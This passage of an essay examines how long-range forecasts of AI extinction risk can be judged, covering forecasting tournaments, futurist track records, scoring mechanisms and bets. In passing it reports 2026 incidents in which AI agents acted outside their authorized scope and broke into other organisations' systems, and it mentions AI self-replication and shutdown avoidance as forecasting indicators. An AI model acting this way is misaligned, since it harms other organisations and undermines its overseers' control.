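He thought Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems, but most questions in the tournament that produced the superforecasters were about the next one to six months. A forecast made in 2022 about extinction by 2100 covers a period more than 150 times as long as a six-month forecast does.

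### Bombs and borders

Tetlock's older project included some 25-year questions, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Fifteen participants counted as experts on nuclear weapons and nine as experts on borders. The researchers compared them with the other participants, who were highly educated generalists.

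They also compared everyone with two simple rules. One gives every event a probability of 0%, on the assumption that nothing will change. The other gives every event the frequency with which such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and period | No-change rule | True-frequency rule | Generalists | Experts |
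|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly beat both rules over 10 and 25 years, and they did better than the generalists over every period. On borders, the experts and generalists both beat the rules, but the experts did no better than the generalists.

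*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, measured how well people distinguished countries that went nuclear from countries that didn't. Over 5 years, an expert's forecast for a country that went nuclear had a 98% chance of being higher than another expert's forecast for a country that didn't. Over 25 years, the chance was still 97%. For generalists it fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders the equivalent figure fell from about 86% to 75% for both groups. Experts therefore kept their lead on nuclear questions over 25 years, and accuracy fell faster on borders, where expertise gave no advantage.

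The nuclear proliferation forecasts are probably the best evidence that short-range skill can carry over, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Only three countries on the list went nuclear. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. All these tests came within 18 years of the forecasts, and most came within ten. Because the forecasts were cumulative, an expert who saw in 1997 that Pakistan was about to test a bomb got credit for it over 5, 10 and 25 years. One participant that year wrote that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. That was an excellent forecast, but it came from knowing about existing weapons programmes, and no expert had to foresee one that hadn't started.

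Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. To give forecasters a fair chance, they chose subjects that change slowly. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so they had to round small risks down to zero or up to 10%. Zero made up 65% of all their answers.

One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, suggested that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular enough for someone to learn, but not so regular that everyone already knows them. Specialists can track the materials, skills and motives a country needs to build a bomb, but borders change for many different local reasons. If Treisman is right, how much expertise helps in forecasting AI depends on which of these cases AI resembles. Building powerful AI looks more like building a bomb, since it takes chips, electricity and researchers that we can count. What happens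 to humanity afterwards may be more like a border change, with causes that are harder to learn.

### The nuclear war that didn't happen

In 1997 Tetlock's participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is the question in the study most like one about human extinction, because nobody had used one in combat since 1945 and a single use would be a disaster.

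| Period from 1997 | Nuclear experts' average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the experts have the better scores so far. If one had broken out in the first ten years, their average Brier score on these questions would have been worse than everyone else's (0.85 against 0.73). Their lead therefore depends on a single outcome. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the yearly risk might have been 5%, and the world got lucky, or it might have been a billion times smaller.

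The experts' numbers do fit together better. If the chance of nuclear war is 5% in each decade, the chance over a century is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%, exactly what they said. The same calculation turns the others' 13% into 75%, although they said 42%. (These are averages of many people's answers, so individual generalists may have been more consistent than this suggests.) But the two groups gave almost the same chance of war by 2097. Even if we were sure that the experts' skill would last a century, it wouldn't help us choose between 40% and 42%.

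### Grading the futurists

Another way to get more outcomes is to study people who made many predictions. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, looked at Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. He chose them because they had thought about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb Research did the work for him, searching about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scoring those made at least 30 years ahead.

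| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

The table leaves out predictions that Arb found ambiguous. A prediction counted as difficult if it was unusually detailed or went beyond the trends of its time. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road.

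Karnofsky calls Asimov's results impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He argues that forecasts of transformative AI involve far more work than these writers' casual remarks, and that we should take the forecasts seriously even if they are no better. That seems reasonable if the claim is only that AI might transform society this century, because a chance anywhere near 50% would matter enormously. But a hit rate of about half doesn't mean any particular prediction has a 50% chance of coming true. The hit rate depends on how many easy predictions a writer mixed in with the hard ones, and the writers gave no probabilities to score.

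Someone who insists on dates would also object that most of the predictions had none, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Some of the marking is debatable too. Heinlein claimed in 1949 that space travel was much less than 50 years away, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later. A reader of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong noticed that Arb had marked the claim as incorrect.

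Dan Luu, a programmer who blogs about technology, is much harsher. He checked futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found that they all had poor records. Of the predictions he could judge, he marked 7% of Ray Kurzweil's as accurate, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. For contrast, he added some people he remembered as having done well, including the software engineer Steve Yegge at 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%. Luu admits that choosing them from memory introduces bias, and Caplan mostly made conservative predictions by betting against other people's bad ones.

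Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to everything and seldom examined their mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu points out that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and was tending to shrink. The people who did well knew their subjects deeply and learned from their errors. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he considers the futurists' poor record evidence against current efforts to predict the long-run future.

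Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Luu is about which forecasters to count and how to score them. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis claimed that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true and cited a list on Wikipedia. Luu scored the same list at 7%. Since scores for one list can differ that much, the gap between Luu's 7% for Kurzweil and the 44% for Asimov doesn't tell us much about which man was the better forecaster.

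Comparing one person's predictions over different ranges is a little safer. Karnofsky cites two reviews of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Kurzweil's predictions about 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, while those about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right. We would expect this if accuracy falls with distance, but his predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder.

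A hit rate also doesn't show how confident the forecasters were. About 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) were accurate, according to a later review. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser had taken Kahn and Wiener to be 90–95% sure of their forecasts and concluded, as Karnofsky reports, that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that people can make interesting predictions with a decent chance of being right and still be far too sure of them. On that reading, the old futurists' record is some reason to listen to people who expect transformative AI, but very little reason to accept a probability of 95%.

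### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people answered both short-range and long-range questions, which was mostly impossible in the historical studies. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They answered 172 questions, some about the next couple of years and some about 2100.

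*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. The Institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate, but it could reward accuracy directly only on questions that would resolve soon.

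The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had four months to close this gap and a financial reason to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

The superforecasters and the experts may have kept disagreeing partly because of the question of whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next few months, and the experts had earned theirs by studying the subject. A superforecaster who believed her skill would carry over had little reason to defer to people without it, and an expert who believed it wouldn't had little reason to defer to her. A better argument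 about AI could not have settled the matter, because they disagreed about what makes a forecaster trustworthy.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range numbers resemble opinion polls more than forecasts. They can be both, but a poll of experts measures only what experts believe, and we need separate evidence that those beliefs are accurate.

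### Three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities the groups had given to the actual results on four tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages.

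| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are far from independent, because they mostly reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. A fairer estimate is perhaps the factor from a single question, which is between two and four.

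The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but less accurate on the climate questions. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected their own technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, so their better results on AI may be partly due to a general optimism about their own subjects.

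Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

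The Forecasting Research Institute says these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The no-change rule can't help us forecast extinction, though, because it gives extinction a probability of 0% every year and would be right every year until extinction happened.

The Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can therefore use this tournament to claim that accurate forecasters share their view.

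This doesn't prove that short-range skill is worthless over longer periods. With 169 people, a true correlation of 0.15 would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Thirty-eight questions also measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes any real link harder to detect. The study doesn't test long-range accuracy itself, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. If accurate people had converged on one estimate, we would have some reason to prefer it, but they remained as divided as everyone else.

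### The 2026 panel

In November 2025 the Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to 339 experts roughly every month. The Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent results on AI tests suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts also underestimated progress in 2022, though by less than superforecasters did.

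The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who accepted both the 80% and the 2050 date would therefore give only a 40% chance of such AI by 2050, which is half of 80%.

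The superforecasters' median date is now slightly earlier than the experts'. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. The questions and participants differ, so we can't measure how far anyone's view has moved, but superforecasters don't seem to consistently expect later dates than experts.

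How much the panel's short-range errors should change its long-range dates depends on why the experts made them. If they underestimate how fast AI improves, the dates should move earlier. For example, if progress is one and a half times as fast as they think, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to 16, and the date moves to 2042. AI Futures Project adjusts the dates in *AI 2027* by a similar method. But if the experts expect good test scores to matter little, because most jobs involve long, messy work that no test captures, they could be badly wrong about the scores and still right about 2050.

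### From capabilities to catastrophe

Correcting a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive may not change a forecast of extinction much, even if the correction is well founded. Suppose that AI can cause extinction only if it first becomes very powerful. A forecaster's probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is then the probability that powerful AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the probability that it kills everyone if it arrives.

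Two people could both reach the median superforecaster's 0.38% in very different ways:

| | Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | Chance of extinction if it arrives | Chance of extinction | The same, once powerful AI is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 75% | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.5% |
| Dan | 5% | 7.6% | 0.38% | 7.6% |

If rapid progress convinces both Carla and Dan that powerful AI is coming, Carla's estimate of the chance of extinction hardly changes, because she already expected the technology and thinks people will survive it. Dan's estimate rises twentyfold. His low number depended on his doubts about the technology, so his mistake about capabilities also invalidates his extinction forecast.

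Someone who gives powerful AI an 80% chance, like the median member of the 2026 panel, is in nearly the same position as Carla. Becoming certain that it will arrive can raise her probability of extinction by only a quarter. If the danger is small and roughly constant each year, an earlier arrival that means 70 years of exposure before 2100 instead of 50 would raise it by about another two-fifths. Together these changes would take her from 0.38% to about 0.7%, still well short of the AI experts' 3%. People might also have less time to prepare, which would raise the danger further, but to know by how much, she would need a view about what the preparations could achieve, and she can't get that from a score on a mathematics test.

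*Futurism's Track Record* reports that futurists have been far better at predicting what technology would make possible than at predicting its long-term social consequences, where they did no better than anyone else. This is an impression from reading many old predictions, not a systematic survey. If it is right, the experts' better forecasts of AI's abilities in 2022 are only weak evidence that they are also right about extinction.

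A worried expert could reply that the superforecasters' mistakes have a common cause. Perhaps they distrust any forecast of dramatic change, and gave Olympiad gold 2.3% and extinction 0.38% for the same reason. That habit would undermine both numbers, and would also explain why the superforecasters did better than the experts on green hydrogen, where dramatic change didn't come. We can't tell from their medians whether they have this habit, but their reasons could help. A superforecaster who gave extinction a low probability because she thought AI would stay weak has lost her main argument, while the case for a low probability is nearly as strong as before if it assumed that AI would become powerful and people would keep control of it.

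## How forecasts can be judged before or without the outcome

The outcome of an extinction forecast will come too late to be useful, so researchers instead compare the forecast with other people's forecasts, the forecaster's own answers to related questions, earlier events, or what people do with their money.

### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict one another. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks both teams the same question. A forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median, so the organiser can pay her as soon as everyone has answered. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer they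 can find is the natural one to converge on.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If they all say zero, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work and that Bob and Charlie know somebody does. They also assume that anyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. This last assumption is doubtful for AI, since the people who studied the danger for the Forecasting Research Institute ended up with estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

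In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who estimated ten quantities for the end of that month, such as new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first had no reward for accuracy. The second competed for $100 prizes for the estimates closest to the real outcomes, and the third competed for the same prizes for the estimates closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the unrewarded group's average, so a more negative number is better.

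| Reward | Error in best guesses | Error in the whole range given |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| For matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| For matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

For best guesses, predicting the superforecasters' answers worked about as well as predicting the outcome, but it worked slightly worse for the whole range. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and finds a flaw in the test. The participants were predicting experts whom they probably expected to be close to the truth, which gave them a stronger reason to look for it than predicting people like themselves would have. Karger and colleagues had also promised the superforecasters prizes for matching the real outcomes, an incentive that would be impossible with an extinction question.

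In their other study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy.

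We can check the teams' forecasts of total deaths, but not the effect of a policy that the government didn't adopt. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

So agreement can't substitute for truth when everyone shares a bias. Suppose the true figure is *T*, and each forecaster's evidence is off by a shared error *b* plus a private error. The private errors mostly cancel out in a team's median, but *b* doesn't, so both teams' medians are close to *T* + *b*. A forecaster who knew *T* would lose money by reporting it. If the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 deaths would have scored poorly.

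A forecaster may also ignore information she thinks the other team lacks, a problem Karger and colleagues expect large teams to reduce. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that people will accept once they find them, but not with a disputed argument that everyone has read and half the readers reject.

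The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Under this method, a participant would have earned full marks for correctly predicting either the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI or the AI experts' median, although the experts' median was about eight times as high.

The method also has a more modest use, which is to test whether people understand views they don't share. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests also scoring people on how well they predict which questions others will find informative and which explanations they will find insightful. A sceptic who can predict what worried experts will say shows that she understands their view, even if she and they are both wrong about extinction.

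### The last forecaster as judge

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a prediction market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The organiser then treats the final forecast as if it were the truth and pays the earlier forecasters for moving the market towards it, except for the last few, who receive a flat fee. If the final forecast is *r*, a forecaster who moved the market from *p* to *q* earns

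*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For example, if the market closes at 30%, someone who moved it from 10% to 20% earns about 0.13 points, and someone who moved it from 20% to 10% loses the same amount.

The flat fee prevents forecasters from gaining by misleading the final forecaster. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 49% chance, and the next and final forecaster knows almost nothing. If the first one claims 99%, the final forecaster will probably believe her and say about 99% too. Under a simple score based on their agreement, she would lose about 0.06 points for lying and 0.69 for being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay people according to the final forecast only if enough others have added information in between to weaken the lie's effect. They prove that a forecaster then does best by being honest, provided everyone else is honest.

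The proof assumes that the forecasters' pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the event happens. Suppose a market puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and ten people have read the same essay, which ought to double the odds. Together they should move the market to about 2%. If each of them assumes the others haven't read it, they will double the odds ten times and move the market to 91%. Everyone paid according to the final forecast will then profit.

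It also assumes that all forecasters are perfectly rational and would give the same probability if they had the same evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues build on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that such people can't knowingly keep disagreeing. The worried experts and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project knew each other's probabilities and reasons and still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. So at least one of these assumptions fails on the question we would most like such a market to answer. Srinivasan and colleagues left tests with real people to later work.

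### The truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist, proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person what she thinks and how she expects everyone else to answer. She earns points for predicting the others' answers accurately and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose the members of a panel must say whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 5%. On average they predict that 25% of the panel will say yes, but 40% do. Each yes then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47 points, and each no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. Prelec argues that a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Someone who thinks the answer is yes should therefore expect more yes answers than someone who thinks it is no, so she should also expect yes to be more common than the panel predicts. If everyone reasons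 this way, members maximize their expected scores by answering honestly.

Lehmann says most experiments on the serum haven't tested the scoring itself, because it is so hard to explain that researchers usually just tell people honest answers will earn them the most. Saying this seems to make people more honest. In one experiment, people asked to imagine donating said they would give away 77% of their earnings. Others who were also told that honesty would earn them more said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the money was real. In another experiment, without any such announcement, people became more accurate as they saw their scores. Lehmann still concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is too weak to recommend using them yet.

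In a test of a simpler method that rewards people for giving matching reports, participants soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. The game was simple and repeated many times, which made cheating unusually easy.

Even if the Bayesian truth serum makes everyone on a panel honest, it only reveals what they believe. Suppose 40% of the panel entered the field after reading the same few books, and the other members underestimate how many did. Those readers' answer will be more common than the panel expects, whether or not the books are right.

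### Numbers that can't all be right

A forecaster can also give herself away without anyone else's help. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists checks for the kind of incoherence that a Dutch Book exploits. A forecaster must give the same answer to two wordings of one question, for example. Another rule covers any two events *A* and *B*:

P(*A*) + P(*B*) = P(*A* or *B*) + P(*A* and *B*)

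Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100, a 5% chance that a pandemic does, and a 30% chance that at least one of them does. The chance that both do would then be 10% + 5% − 30%, or −15%, which is impossible.

De Finetti showed that for any contradictory set of forecasts, there is a consistent set with a better total Brier score whatever happens. In her case, 15%, 10% and 25% is one such consistent set. The table shows the total penalty for the three forecasts in each case.

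| What happens by 2100 | Penalty for 10%, 5% and 30% | Penalty for 15%, 10% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither catastrophe | 0.1025 | 0.0950 |
| Only the AI catastrophe | 1.3025 | 1.2950 |
| Only the pandemic | 1.4025 | 1.3950 |
| Both | 2.2025 | 2.0950 |

We therefore know today that the revised forecasts will do better, which is rare for questions about 2100. But we don't know which of the original numbers was wrong. The forecaster could also remove the contradiction by lowering her 30% to 15%, or by raising her 10% to 25%, and these changes would justify very different levels of worry about AI.

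Researchers mostly use consistency checks on AI forecasters, which can answer thousands of related questions without remembering their earlier answers. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed these checks to catch errors by AI systems whose answers people can't verify. One check looks for probabilities that fall when they shouldn't, as when a system says an event is less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2050. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores on resolved questions.

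A forecaster who fails the consistency checks should be trusted less, but passing them is only weak evidence of good forecasting. A model that reasons better will probably contradict itself less and forecast better, but a person can quickly remove her contradictions without learning anything about AI. We also can't use the checks to choose between the worried experts' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%.

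### Asking what would change people's minds

If two forecasters are both consistent, an event before the outcome might still show which of them understands the situation better, but such events are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI experts about which events would change their minds about the danger, and turned the answers into forecasting questions. A conditional tree arranges such questions by date, with branches for yes and no. At the end of each branch, the forecaster gives her probability for the ultimate question, assuming the answers along that branch.

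Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a study in which 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalists took part between May 2022 and October 2023. The study's ultimate question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The most informative indicators included whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would double every two years until 2030, and whether people would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it had sought power.

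McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question was by asking superforecasters how likely each answer was and what they would think of the ultimate question after learning it. A question scores well if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecaster's view of the ultimate question a lot. By this measure, the questions from the interviews that were due to resolve by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. However, only eight superforecasters gave estimates, and the measure depends on their being right about what would change their minds. If a forecaster is too stubborn to expect any answer to change her view, every question will score as uninformative.

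The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its project with sceptics and worried experts. The sceptics were usually unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would take the danger more seriously if real systems showed dangerous abilities. One of the questions that best divided the groups was whether, by 2030, evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The worried group said they would worry less if nobody found one, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing.

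Most of the other questions mattered more to one group than to the other. The worried experts cared most about whether AI safety research would succeed, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An event can therefore change one group's view without changing the other's. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often start from different views of the world. If so, a shared list of questions may leave out the distinctions that one side considers most important.

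### An update between two world-models

Ann has divided her credence between two world-models. If an AI system escapes, she should shift credence towards the more worrying model, because an escape was more probable under it. By Bayes' theorem, her new odds between the models are her old odds multiplied by the ratio of the escape's probabilities under the two models.

Suppose a reader gives 30% weight to a pessimistic view, in which AI systems develop aims of their own as they become more capable, and 70% to a sceptical view, in which they are ordinary software with ordinary faults. The chance of catastrophe is 50% on the pessimistic view and 1% on the sceptical one, so the reader's overall probability is 15.7%. In January, the chance that an AI agent will break into another organisation's computers by the end of the year is 80% on the pessimistic view and 40% on the sceptical one. If an agent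 does so, the odds for the pessimistic view double from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises its weight to 46% and the reader's probability of catastrophe to 23.6%.

If the sceptical model had given the break-in a different probability, the same event would have moved the reader by a different amount:

| Chance the sceptical model gave the break-in | Weight on the worried model afterwards | Probability of catastrophe afterwards |
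|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 38.9% |
| 40% | 46% | 23.6% |
| 70% | 33% | 17.1% |
| 80% | 30% | 15.7% |

If break-ins happen, they count against a sceptic only if the sceptic thought them less likely than the worried forecaster did, and they count heavily if the sceptic thought them very unlikely. If neither wrote down a probability in January, each can claim in December to have held whichever one suits them.

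### Did the incidents of 2026 test anyone?

Something like this happened in 2026, when AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents had acted outside their authorized scope, in some cases by getting into other organisations' systems. People who fear AI could say they had warned about this, and people who don't could say that software had malfunctioned and its makers had caught the problem.

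Neither side had published much that would let us choose a row. Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to have drives that nobody intended, but their book gave no probability for incidents of this kind by a particular date. Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which is compatible with agents breaking rules for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies to be required to report serious incidents, so they presumably expected some.

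The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project came closest to a commitment, because they said in advance that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. By that standard, the incidents should probably have made them more worried. It is less clear how much more, since an agent that leaves its authorized scope hasn't necessarily shown that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The indicator about shutting down a power-seeking system is also hard to apply, because a judge would have to decide whether an agent that broke the rules to finish a task its makers had set was seeking power.

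The incidents count against confident predictions that AI agents would stay within bounds. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because rule-breaking in pursuit of an assigned task fits both the worried and the sceptical world-model fairly well. Evidence that agents had resisted people's attempts to stop them would distinguish the two models better, as would a record of whether such incidents became rarer after companies corrected the faults. Not every incident is fresh evidence. If a second break-in is 90% likely under both models once there has been one, it shouldn't change anyone's view of which model is right.

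### Paying the pessimist first

A bet requires people to settle on terms in advance. In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky made the best-known bet on human extinction. In their bet, the optimist pays at once, a design that two readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues later discussed. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms, under which Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The world hasn't ended, under these terms, if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Caplan would win even if AI had killed nearly everyone.

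If money were worth the same in 2030 as in 2017, Yudkowsky would break even at a 50% chance of doom, because he would have to repay double half the time. But money now is worth more than money later, since he could invest it. If the yearly interest rate after inflation is *i*, the break-even probability is

1 − (1 + *i*)¹³/2

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
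|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

At 5.5% a year, $100 doubles in 13 years, so someone who had to borrow at that rate could sensibly accept the bet without expecting any catastrophe. Caplan therefore calls it mainly a bet that interest rates will stay below 5.5%. He also needs Yudkowsky, or his heirs, to pay. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance they wouldn't, then at 2% interest he should offer the bet only if he put the chance of doom below about 28%.

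Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky doesn't show that Yudkowsky's probability was above 35%. In the comments on Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit this pattern by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. He said the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". Another commenter noted that the stakes were trivial for both men.

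Later bets have been larger. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn accepted $250 from him on the same terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet with an optimist who put the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million. The optimist paid €10,000 in 2024, and Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any heir is alive at the end of 2027. Repaying double after less than four years is like borrowing at about 20% a year after inflation. Few people would accept that just for a loan, so this bet is better evidence of a sincere belief. At 2% interest, its break-even probability is about 46%. But the €10,000 went to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If he thought an early donation could help prevent the catastrophe, he might have accepted even if he put its probability below 46%.

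The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan. For the pessimist, it hardly differs from one. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 2% after inflation, he would have received about $155 instead of $100 for promising to repay $200 in 2030, and he wouldn't have had to repay the bank either if the world had ended.

### Interest rates as a forecast

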